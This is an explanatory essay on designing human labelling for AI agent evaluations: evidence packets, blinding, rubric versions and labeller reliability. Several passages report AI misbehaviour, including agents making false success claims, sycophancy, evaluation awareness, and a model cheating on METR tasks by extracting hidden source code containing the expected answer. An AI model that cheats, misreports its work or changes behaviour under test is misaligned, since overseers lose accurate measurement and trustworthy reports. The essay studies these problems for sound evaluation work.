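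Every added question takes labelling time, so a reasonable test for splitting a verdict is whether the separate answers could lead someone to act differently. For example, a wrong charge calls for a refund and perhaps a block on the payment tool, while a slow but harmless loop may call for only a limit on the number of steps.

### Acts and motives

Labellers need much more evidence to judge that an agent meant to deceive than to judge that it gave false information, because they must establish a motive as well as an act. If an airline agent tells a passenger that her refund has gone through when it hasn't, the agent has given false information, but the false statement alone doesn't show an intent to deceive.

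| Question | Evidence needed | Explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Was the statement false? | The exact words in context, and a reliable record of the facts at that moment | The agent was describing what would happen next, or the facts changed later |
| Did the agent have information that contradicted it? | The messages and tool results that had reached the agent by then, in the form in which it received them | The result arrived afterwards, or software had cut off the important part |
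| Did the agent mean to deceive? | All of the above, with signs that it recognised the statement as false and made it so that the passenger would believe it | The agent misread the result, confused two bookings, or habitually announces success after a tool call |

Labellers can usually tell from a good evidence packet whether the statement was false and whether the agent had contrary information, but judging motive often takes more than one transcript. Evaluators might rerun the task without the reason to lie, for example by no longer rewarding the agent for closed cases, and see whether the false statements stop. The agent's written reasoning can also help, but it isn't conclusive, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

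One of Lù and colleagues' runs shows how easily a labeller could go wrong. An agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. If it had made this claim only to a user, a labeller might have called it a lie. Because the claim appears in its reasoning, a mistake is at least as good an explanation.

Labels for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, can also mix acts with motives. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking for excessive agreement, such as "You're absolutely right", and for insincere praise. Labellers can easily find the phrase, but to judge whether the agreement was excessive, they need to know if the user was right. Calling praise "insincere" is a claim about motive. Labellers could more easily answer a question like "Did the agent abandon a correct answer after the user objected without giving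 a new reason?"

The same guide suggests searching for words such as "test" and "scenario" to find evaluation awareness, an agent's recognition that it is being tested. Its example scanner, a program that searches transcripts for a pattern, returns yes, no or unsure, quotes the suspicious details and reports whether the agent mentions a test only in its reasoning. These results record whether the agent mentioned a test, but evaluators would have to compare the run with others that lack those details to find out whether the agent behaved differently as a result.

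The clue that leads an agent to suspect a test can be hard to spot. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", and researchers noticed this only later. A labeller who was not shown the error messages would see an agent that suspected a test for no apparent reason. Dubois and colleagues list how best to identify evaluation awareness in logs as an open question.

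### Building the evidence packet

For a question about compliance, an evidence packet starts with the policy in force when the agent acted. The labellers may need all of it or only the clauses in question. *NOMOS* tried both on a sample of 160 state-changing calls. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a second opinion, and the model judged each call once with the full policy and once with only the clauses that the automated checker covered. A judge with the full policy may object to something that the checker was never designed to detect, and limiting the judge to the covered clauses removes that source of disagreement.

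The same model received the uncut conversation up to the call in question and nothing after it. This prevents hindsight, such as a passenger's later angry message, from influencing a verdict on whether the agent had grounds to act. For a question about the result, however, labellers need to see the ending.

The packet must also include every relevant tool call with its full result. If labellers are judging whether the agent tried to do something forbidden, the packet must include blocked attempts, which may be recorded in a separate log.

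Labellers sometimes need a deciding fact that isn't in the transcript. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that look normal and have the user's approval but break an organisation's policy because of facts the agent can't see. For example, an agent may send a document without knowing who the recipient is. A labeller needs the recipient's details to decide whether sending it broke the policy. Whoever prepares the labeller's packet should mark those details as unavailable to the agent, or the labeller may conclude that the agent ignored them.

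Cutting text from what a labeller sees can lead even a careful labeller to the wrong verdict. Suppose an airline's policy says that basic fares are non-refundable unless the airline has moved the flight by more than three hours. A passenger with a basic fare asks for a refund, and the agent looks up her booking. The tool result is 2,400 characters long. The fare type is near the beginning, and a line near the end records that the airline moved the departure by five hours. The agent grants the refund. A labeller who sees the full result correctly answers "complied with the policy: yes".

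Now suppose the software that builds the packets keeps only the first 1,000 characters of each tool result. The labeller sees a basic fare, finds no evidence of a schedule change and answers "no". A second labeller with the same packet will probably agree. When the team later tests an LLM judge that has the full result, the judge correctly answers "yes" but is marked wrong because the reference label is "no".

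The cut could also have happened earlier, if the software running the agent had shortened the result before the agent read it. The agent would then have granted the refund without knowing of any grounds for it, and the decision would have been correct only by luck. A packet should therefore contain the full result and mark which part reached the agent.

Long transcripts have to be cut. Dubois and colleagues suggest that reading about five turns on either side of an important moment can be more helpful than reading the whole transcript. That may be enough to judge whether a reply was rude, but not to answer questions that depend on much earlier messages. It is safest to settle the question before deciding what to leave out. Each cut should have a visible note of how much is missing and a link to the full text. Labellers also need the option to answer "can't tell from this packet", because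 otherwise they have to guess.

The agent's reasoning is useful for questions about what the agent knew or intended, but it can mislead a reader about what happened. In another of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened an item from the first row and wrote in its reasoning that it was the right one. An LLM judge without the screenshots accepted this claim. Labellers can guard against this by recording their verdict on the act before they see the reasoning.

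### Blinding and anchoring

Blinding means withholding information that could sway a labeller without helping to answer the question. Dubois and colleagues recommend that labellers see neither the automated verdicts nor the results that the researcher expects. If researchers label transcripts to test their own scanner, the guide recommends randomising the order. Hiding the name of the agent's model, as Im's packets did, is also sensible, because a labeller who admires a model may give it the benefit of the doubt. Labellers can still recognise some models by their style, so evaluators can ask them afterwards to guess which model they were reading and check whether they do better than chance.

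Blinding labellers can conflict with giving them the evidence they need. To recognise that an agent cheated on a task, a labeller may need to know the intended solution, and Dubois and colleagues recommend giving scanners that kind of context. But a packet can include the intended solution and still leave out whether the agent passed and what any automated judge concluded.

One reason to show labellers automated verdicts is that checking an answer seems quicker than producing one. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 paid online workers, who made over 7,000 annotations. The workers read excerpts from community discussions in New York and Boston and marked the themes that applied, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers had no help. Others saw suggestions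 from a language model, either as text below the excerpt, as text attributed to AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

The suggestions didn't make the workers faster. On the New York excerpts, workers without suggestions averaged 54.3 seconds and those with them averaged between 66.2 and 91.1, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. The workers with suggestions mostly reported more confidence in their answers. Their labels also moved towards the model's, enough to change the distribution significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues used these labels as ground truth to score language models, the models' reported performance rose significantly.

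Only the labels had changed, not the models' answers. The themes were open to interpretation, and the workers often disagreed even without suggestions, so the effect may be smaller for a question with a checkable answer, such as whether the agent looked up a date. The experiment didn't cover long agent transcripts, where labellers might rely on suggestions even more because reading takes much longer.

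Telling people that a suggestion comes from AI doesn't necessarily make them more critical of it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked teachers to mark student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, attributed either to a person or to AI. Silicon Canals reports that the study involved 1,339 teachers in Greece and that the suggested mark was always five. This was too harsh for some teachers' student, who had four of five answers right and deserved an eight, and too generous for others', who had one right and deserved a two.

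The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's own mark and the fair one. When the suggested mark was harsh, the gap was 22% larger if teachers believed the suggestion came from AI, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. When it was generous, the source made no statistically significant difference. Every teacher in this comparison saw a suggested mark, so the 22% is the added effect of the AI label, not the full effect of seeing a suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment measured that full effect, and its workers rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not the form attributed them to AI, so hiding the source is a poor substitute for hiding the suggestion.

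A team that still wants a judge's help in catching oversights can show the labeller the judge's answer after they have recorded a verdict. If the labeller then notices a tool result they had missed and changes the verdict, the team should keep both versions and test the judge against the first, since the judge influenced the second.

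## Writing the rubric and fixing its version

Two labellers with the same complete packet can still disagree about whether an answer with one small mistake counts as accurate. A rubric settles such questions in writing, ideally before labelling starts. If someone changes the rubric later, the verdicts can change even though the system under test hasn't.

### What a usable rubric contains

Suppose the question is whether an airline's agent had a passenger's consent before it charged her card. An instruction to answer "yes" if she consented leaves the labeller to decide what counts as consent. A more useful rubric would define "yes" to mean that the agent stated the amount and the passenger agreed to it before the charge, and "no" to mean that the agent charged her without that exchange. It would also need rules for edge cases, such as whether "fine, whatever" counts as agreement, and worked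 examples of both answers. In one example, the passenger agrees to $80 and the agent charges $95, and the verdict is "no" because she never agreed to the higher amount.

Besides "can't tell from this packet", labellers need an "other" answer for cases that don't fit any of the rubric's answers. It helps to keep the two separate because "can't tell" means the packet needs improving, while "other" means the rubric does. Dubois and colleagues suggest an "other" category for LLM judges that sort transcripts into several classes, since it can reveal kinds of cases that nobody found while exploring the data.

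Precise definitions are hard to write. The same guide defines a partial refusal as a run in which the agent shows some refusal but ultimately makes meaningful progress. Its example tasks are security challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden code. One labeller might count a scan of the target system as meaningful progress, while another might require at least one working attack, so the rubric still needs a rule for what qualifies.

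Dubois and colleagues also recommend that the rubric include anything that affects what counts as each score. The judge's prompt should cover only the procedure, such as how to format the answer. Human labellers read the rubric but not the prompt. If an engineer finds the judge too strict about consent and adds a line to its prompt saying that "fine, whatever" counts as agreement, the judge applies a rule that the labellers never saw. Some of its apparent errors are then differences between two standards.

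A criterion is easier to apply when a labeller can point to what decides it. *LH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long agent tasks, compared two rubrics for agents that turn visual designs into code. A language model wrote the first, which had eight criteria and vague levels from "Inadequate" to "Expert". Domain experts wrote the second, which had four criteria with boundaries visible in the transcript, such as whether the agent created a certain file before writing any components. Agreement between judges was 0.15 kappa higher with the second rubric. The rubrics also differed in who wrote them and how many criteria they had, so the gain may not come from the boundaries alone. A visible boundary can also make a criterion less valid, because an agent can create the right file first and still plan badly.

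Adding criteria can also cause correct work to fail. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges grade reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. The researchers had planted the weaknesses, so they knew which reports were correct. A report had to meet every criterion to pass. The judges passed about 96% of the correct reports when using rubrics of six hand-written criteria, but about 4% when using rubrics of twelve model-written ones. They rejected every flawed report with both kinds of rubric. Changing the judge model moved these figures by only a few points. Most of the model-written criteria that failed correct reports required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on how to fix the problem.

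A rubric can be too strict even if each criterion looks reasonable. If ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, and their errors are independent, only about 60% of good answers pass all ten. The rule for combining criteria therefore belongs in the rubric too. When Asgari and colleagues allowed one failed criterion instead of none, with the criteria unchanged, the share of correct reports that passed one rubric rose from 5.6% to 69.4%.

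### One reading or the labeller's own

A rubric can ask labellers to apply one standard or to give their own view. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first prescriptive labelling and the second descriptive. A company checking whether its agent followed the refund policy needs prescriptive labels, because a labeller's own view of fair refunds is irrelevant. If it wants to know whether passengers would find a reply rude, it needs descriptive labels.

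The choice determines what disagreement between labellers means. Under a prescriptive rubric, it shows that a labeller made a mistake or that the rubric has a gap, and the team should fix whichever it is. Under a descriptive rubric, the disagreement may be the finding, and a majority vote would discard it. Descriptive labels also need far more people. Representing a population's views on each item may take dozens or hundreds of labellers from that population, which is rarely affordable for hour-long transcripts.

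Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three equal groups, all of which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group was asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and their average agreement was 73.9%, with a kappa of 0.20. The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and reached 93.7%, with a kappa of 0.78. A control group was asked the same question as the prescriptive group but given only a short definition of hate speech. Its agreement was no better than the descriptive group's, at 72.5% with a kappa of 0.15.

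The control group is the most useful part of the experiment for anyone writing a rubric, because those labellers were given a definition and told to apply it, yet still seem to have fallen back on their own views. The prescriptive group's high agreement doesn't establish validity, so whoever writes a prescriptive rubric still has to defend its standard.

### Rubric scores or preferences

Evaluators can also ask which of two outputs is better, without using criteria. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with rubric scoring on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. For each task, the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to produce excellent, good and intermediate work on traits like precision and nuance. They then tested which method better recovered the intended order.

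For each task, each of the 51 practising lawyers either scored three outputs with a rubric written by legal experts or stated a preference for each of the three possible pairs. Each lawyer alternated between the two methods from task to task, never using both on the same task. The study collected 1,539 scores and 1,530 preferences.

| Measure | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality output favoured, per comparison | 66.9% | 54.2% |
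| Correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Preferences did better on every measure. The gap looks larger in the correlations than it is for a single judgement, where guessing would score 50%, because the correlations pool about 50 judgements per task and rank only three quality levels. Even a modest edge over guessing can therefore put the levels in perfect order.

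Length accounts for much of the edge. The better outputs were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues ran 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which output was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share holds for the whole dataset, removing it would lower the preferences to roughly 56%, just above the rubrics' 54.2%, though nobody made the same adjustment to the rubric scores. Length also isn't purely a bias, since a thorough legal memo tends to be longer than a careless one.

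The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the test. Legal experts wrote them to check the content of each task, while the quality levels differed in general traits such as willingness to take a position. In about three-quarters of single-criterion comparisons, outputs from different levels got the same score. A rubric aimed at those general traits might have separated the levels better.

Preferences were faster and more accurate for ranking open-ended work in this study, but they can't replace a rubric for judging whether an agent complied with a policy. A labeller can prefer one refund conversation to another even when both broke the rules, and the preference doesn't identify which rule either one broke.

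### Criteria change as people read

People often find out what they want from an output only after reading several. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners grade outputs from a model that extracted well-known people and other entities from tweets. The participants had up to 40 minutes and used a tool that turned their criteria into automated checks.

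Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require this of only most entities. One of the two twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad to them, to stay consistent with earlier grades, which made the labels more reliable but less valid.

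A study of nine volunteers recruited on Twitter can show that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's outputs. A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), also found that people added and refined criteria after reading outputs, especially on formatting and readability. It raises the question of whether they had discovered what they cared about or were reacting to those particular outputs. A team could find out by applying the new criterion to a fresh batch from another model. If it never separates good answers from bad ones there, it probably described only the first batch.

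If a labeller relaxes "all" to "most" at item 40 of 100, the first 39 labels follow a different criterion from the rest, and a plain list of passes and fails doesn't show where the change happened. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought everyone should look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria, which is a sensible minimum for a pilot. The team can revise the rubric freely during the pilot, then freeze it, give it a version number and a date, and start the real labelling on other items. The criteria will still drift after that, but the team gives each change a new version number and decides what to do about the earlier labels, as when Im's labellers narrowed their policy criterion.

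### One system, two pass rates

A hypothetical company tests a health chatbot on 200 answers. Version 1 of its rubric requires only accuracy, and 170 answers (85%) pass. A doctor then points out that an accurate answer about chest pain can still be dangerous if it leaves out when to seek urgent care. Version 2 also requires that advice wherever it is relevant. Thirty of the 170 accurate answers fail the new requirement, so the pass rate falls to 70% (140 answers) even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

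If the company records only the rates, the next comparison will mislead it. Suppose the old model gets 85% under version 1 and 70% under version 2, and a new model gets 78% under version 2. The new model is eight points better on the same standard, but looks seven points worse next to the old 85%. The company can avoid this error by labeling one shared set of answers under both versions and publishing the results as a table.

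| | Pass under version 2 | Fail under version 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass under version 1** | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| **Fail under version 1** | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The zero is a useful check because version 2 only adds a requirement, so no answer should go from fail to pass. If eight answers did, the labellers must have changed their minds about accuracy, or someone must have altered that criterion without saying so. Some of the 30 new failures might then have the same cause.

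Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found a similar problem in tau2-bench. Release 1.0.0 changed the evaluation criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, while the airline's database and policy stayed the same. The release notes listed the fixes but included no warning that old and new scores weren't comparable. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved conversations, 77 verdicts flipped, some in each direction. Software produced these verdicts, so the flips didn't come from labellers changing their minds. Models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped places.

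The benchmark's maintainers handled a change to the banking tasks better. They announced that scores from before and after the release would not be comparable, and they published both leaderboards. One model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Liu recommends naming the evaluator version beside every score and publishing the changes for each task whenever anyone regrades old results.

### Which edits need new labels

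Relabelling every item after every rubric edit would be expensive, and most edits don't require it. The table applies to rubrics where an item must meet every criterion to pass.

| Edit to the rubric | Items to look at again |
|---|---|
| Correcting a typo or the layout | None |
| Rewording a criterion without meaning to change it | A sample, to see whether verdicts move |
| Adding a requirement | Items that passed |
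| Dropping a requirement | Items that failed |
| Adding an edge-case rule | Items the rule applies to |
| Splitting a category in two | Items in that category |
| Changing how criteria combine into a verdict | None, if labellers answered each criterion separately |
| Changing what a criterion means | All items |

In the health example, the company needs to recheck only the 170 accurate answers, and only for the urgent-care advice. Judging each criterion separately also saves work when a team drops a requirement, because the team can recalculate the verdicts without anyone rereading the items.

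Rewording is the rubric edit most likely to seem harmless but affect the labels. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) tested four models on 253 items under differently worded rubrics. Moving from a literal to a pragmatic wording changed how the models classified a substantial share of the items. That is a bigger change than swapping a few synonyms, and people may react differently from models, but a small test takes little effort. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) suggests stating in advance what a revision should change. For instance, if the purpose is to remove ambiguity, agreement between labellers or the number of "can't tell" answers should change.

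Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, tried to avoid relabelling after a wider range of edits. Their labellers pick the guideline that fits each item, and a separate table converts guidelines into categories. If the categories change but the guidelines stay the same, researchers only have to edit the table. In a test with 200 news sentences and 12 guidelines, labelling by guideline took about 150 minutes per hundred sentences, against 60 for ordinary labelling. The two labellers using the method also agreed less often about guidelines than about the resulting categories, so a new table could expose disagreements that the old categories had hidden.

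The pair who labelled in the ordinary way reported that they relied less on the guidelines as they went on, and consulted them mainly for hard items. A label marked "version 2" may therefore come from someone who last read version 1, so a team should point out each change to labellers and test them on a few items the change affects.

Teams also use language models to tidy their rubrics, and Asgari and colleagues found this risky. They had Claude models review rubrics for ambiguity and gaps over four rounds. In one run, the share of correct reports that passed the rubric fell from 97.2% to 5.6%, mainly because the model had added demands for advice on fixing the problems. In other runs, the model deleted as vague a criterion that required the report to mention every other real weakness. The original rubric caught every report with an unforeseen omission, but after four rounds it caught at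 most a quarter of them.

Asgari and colleagues treat each edit to the rubric like a change to software. Their safeguard blocks the deletion of any criterion that alone catches a flawed item, blocks new criteria that fail a correct item, and freezes criteria that came from people or labelled examples. With these rules, nine of ten series of revisions stayed within five points of their starting quality. On a set of human-labelled summaries, though, the safeguard recovered only about half of the correct summaries that the revised rubric had failed.

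### When the scoring rule decides the result

Changing how verdicts are converted into a score requires no new labels, but it can change the score greatly. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, found this in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, and estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

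GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. An evaluator can score such a run as a failure because the model didn't do the task as set, score it as a success because the model got the required result, or exclude it.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
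|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

The model and its runs are the same in every row. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting those runs as successes gave a figure far beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable.

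Because METR already had a standard rule, readers can tell that 11.3 hours is the figure that follows its usual method. It is the natural one to compare with results for earlier models scored the same way, but METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The estimate also depends on which runs METR detected as cheating, and METR believes the wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

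## Choosing the labellers, and the limits of one expert

A fixed rubric still needs someone to apply it. Many teams give that job to one expert and treat her answers as final. This is reasonable only if she knows the field, she would give the same answer if she saw the item again, other experts would agree with her, and the property she judges is the one the evaluation is about. Each condition can fail independently. For example, a pathologist who knows her field thoroughly may still read the same slide differently months later.

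### Which field the expert should know

Some questions need an expert. Suppose most travellers believe that an airline must refund any trip it cancels, but the applicable law is less generous. A panel of travellers might unanimously fail an agent that applied the law correctly, and adding more travellers wouldn't help.

It is often unclear what expertise a labeller needs to judge an agent transcript. A cardiologist can judge whether a chatbot's advice on chest pain was safe, but may not notice that an earlier tool call returned an error. An engineer may notice the error but be unable to judge the advice. The labellers in Lù and colleagues' study were experts on web agents, but not necessarily on the IT administration that some of those agents were doing. A team can give the clinical question to a cardiologist and the tool question to an engineer, rather than look for one person who can answer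 both.

A hospital's prestige doesn't show that a particular doctor there can apply a particular rubric, although Högberg and colleagues note that people may see elite hospitals as the source of the best labels. A trial batch of 20 items with checkable answers would be more informative than the hospital's reputation.

Descriptive questions, such as whether passengers would find a reply rude, have no experts in the usual sense, and one etiquette coach can't represent the passengers. The researchers who used 40 contractors' preferences to align a GPT-3 model similarly warned that the contractors were "clearly not representative" of the people the model would affect (quoted by Högberg and colleagues).

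### The same answer twice

Jackson and colleagues (2017) had pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that for atypia, where cells look abnormal but not cancerous, the pathologists agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time (95% confidence interval 47% to 59%). Atypia is a borderline diagnosis, so the figure for ordinary slides is probably higher.

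Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a 2015 study in which agreement between pathologists was about 75% for breast biopsies overall and 48% for atypia. Pathologists therefore agreed with their own earlier readings of these borderline cases barely more often than they agreed with one another. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate papers, but it suggests that some of the apparent disagreement between experts comes from each expert's own inconsistency.

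Evaluators can measure this with little extra work by mixing some old items into a later batch without telling the labeller. Long transcripts are memorable, so the gap should be weeks rather than days. If she changes many of her verdicts, one label isn't enough. Changing none shows only that she is reliable, as Im's LLM judge also was, and not that her verdicts are correct.

### Whether other experts would agree

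The largest body of evidence on experts judging AI answers comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria for scoring the responses, written by 262 physicians, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark. To measure how much physicians agreed, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 of them, each on whether one response met one criterion.

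Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed these verdicts and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so a split usually meant one "met" and one "not met", with nothing to show which was right. The physicians agreed on the other 77.5%, but two people answering at random would agree on about 65% of cases if they answered "met" as often as the physicians did (77% of the time).

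Borgohain and Mariathas also quote OpenAI's range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians. That seems low given a split rate of 22.5%, so the range may come from a measure that gives more weight to the rarer "not met" verdicts.

Replacing a few harsh or careless physicians would have prevented few of the splits. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from how particular physicians reacted to particular cases, together with chance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the split rate by 0.06 percentage points. Most of the physicians were about equally lenient overall, but they were lenient about different cases. One physician's labels might therefore give a fair estimate of a model's average score but be a poor guide to any single response.

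Matching physicians more closely to cases might have helped. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of grading within one's own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, a method too crude to rule out an effect.

Missing information made a clearer difference. In a subset of the data, physicians had separately tagged each conversation by the kind of uncertainty it contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the user's wording was ambiguous. They disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was an open medical question. So when two experts disagree, it makes sense to check that the evidence packet is complete and clear before hiring a third. Better packets wouldn't remove most of the disagreement, though, because the tags explained only about 3% of the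 variation in it.

Clinicians also disagree about responses to people in distress. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional reliance on the chatbot. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI calls this "fair" reliability. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so clinicians might agree more often about ordinary ones.

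The same clinicians judged that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o. Their disagreements don't weaken that comparison much, because differences of opinion tend to average out over hundreds of responses, provided they don't favour one model. The disagreements matter far more if a team treats one clinician's verdict on a single response as correct and marks an automated judge wrong for disagreeing with it.

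The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI has since released a successor, HealthBench Professional, alongside a chatbot for medical staff. Three or more physicians adjudicated every example over three phases of review, according to the teaching slides in OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). That guards against one physician's mistake or unusual view, but an adjudicated answer doesn't show how often the physicians agreed before they discussed it.

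### Judging the right property

Even when experts are knowledgeable, consistent and unanimous, their labels can capture the wrong thing. In Högberg and colleagues' summary, Lebovitz and colleagues (2021) studied AI in a medical setting and found that the labels captured the experts' conclusions (the "know-what" of clinical practice) but not the work of reaching them (the "know-how").

A radiologist reading a scan in the clinic might compare it with last year's, read the referral letter and order another image if a shadow bothered her. She can do none of this on a labelling screen that shows one image and two buttons. If she labels the scan "no tumour" there, the label records a verdict she might not have relied on for a patient. An AI tool could match hundreds of such labels and still perform poorly in a hospital.

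An agent evaluation has the same gap if it asks a tax adviser only whether the agent's final figure was right, because she will also pass an agent that guessed correctly.

Experts can also agree on the question but set the boundaries between categories differently. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for checking explanations that language models write of "features", patterns of activity inside a language model that each respond to something in the text. One feature, for example, responded to words beginning with "sta" but not to "state". Three researchers with one to three years' experience of this work sorted features into five categories, such as "well-explained" and "noisy activation", the latter for features that respond to text with no common pattern.

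Kim and colleagues needed reference labels to score the researchers against. One author and Claude Opus 4.8 separately labelled the 233 features to which at least one researcher had given a final category by hand. The author then chose the final labels after consulting the model's reasons, but without seeing the researchers' labels. This took about eight hours, more time per feature than the researchers had.

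Against this reference, the three researchers' own labels scored 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63 on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each category, macro-F1 combines the share of a labeller's choices that were right with the share of the category's members that the labeller found. It then averages the category scores with equal weight. Two categories had only 16 and 11 features, so a few mistakes there could lower the score a lot.

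The reference is one author's interpretation of the categories, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so these scores don't establish that the researchers were wrong about a third of the time. The researchers differed mainly in how strictly they drew the line between "well-explained" and "noisy activation", and a stricter or more lenient author would have given them different scores. The extra time may have made the author's labels more careful, but reading the model's reasons may also have biased the author towards the model's answers, as suggestions biased the online workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

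Kim and colleagues recommend combining several experts' judgements. Their scores rose from about 0.4 for each researcher's whole session to 0.62 for all three together, but most of the gain came from replacing a classifier's labels with hand-made ones. In each session, the classifier had extended the researcher's labels to features the researcher had not examined by hand, and many of its labels were wrong. Combining the sessions replaced many of the classifier's labels, for a net gain of 158 correct labels summed over the three sessions. Majority voting on the 33 features that more than one researcher had labelled added a net gain of only nine.

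### What a majority adds

Voting works best when labellers make their mistakes independently. Suppose three labellers are each right 85% of the time on yes-or-no questions. All three are right on 0.85³ of the items, or 61.4%, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or 32.5%. The majority is therefore right about 94% of the time.

People with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose something in their training misleads all the labellers on 10% of the items, and their other mistakes are independent. Each labeller is still right 85% of the time, but a majority of three is now right only 89% of the time. More than half the gain from voting is lost, and the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many labellers with that training vote.

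| Labellers | Each right 85%, independent errors | Each right 85%, all misled on 10% of items | Each right 60%, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 60% |
| 3 | 94% | 89% | 65% |
| 5 | 97% | 90% | 68% |
| 11 | over 99% | 90% | 75% |

The column for labellers who are right 60% of the time gives a reason to trust an expert. It takes a majority vote of about 25 untrained people with that accuracy to match an expert who is right 85% of the time. If a question is so misleading that each of them is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy further, and a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

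Which labellers a team adds can therefore matter more than how many. A second labeller from another company or school of thought may catch a mistake that two of the first labeller's colleagues would repeat.

### Dividing a budget between items and labellers

A team with money for 1,000 labels could buy one label for each of 1,000 transcripts or ten for each of 100. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a study of this choice by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. The researchers built a simulator from real ratings of, for example, toxic comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. It generated data for two models, one worse than the other by a controlled amount (The Decoder, *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*). The researchers then checked which combinations of items and raters (their word for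 labellers) would reliably detect the difference, trying between 100 and 50,000 items and up to 500 raters per item.

They found that the usual one, three or five raters per item were often too few, and that evaluators often need more than ten to capture the range of opinion. Sampling error is part of the reason. Suppose 60% of people find a comment toxic. Most of a group of three randomly chosen raters will say "not toxic" 35% of the time, and all three will agree 28% of the time. The share of the three who find it toxic will typically differ from 60% by about 28 percentage points. With ten raters the typical error falls to about 15 points, and with 100 to about 5.

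The best way to divide the budget between items and raters depends on what the evaluator measures. If the score is how often a model matches the majority's answer, adding items helps more than adding raters. If the score compares the model's answers with the full spread of human opinion, the evaluator needs more raters per item to see that spread. Korn and Welty report that around 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are divided well, while a larger budget can still give unreliable results if it is divided badly.

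Earlier studies seem to disagree on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item, but their findings can both be right. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that giving each document one rating produced more stable rankings than giving half as many documents two ratings each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found, in simulations based on seven datasets, that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible than fewer ratings on more items. The first study compared one rating with two, so it doesn't show what ten or 100 would do, and the two studies used different measures.

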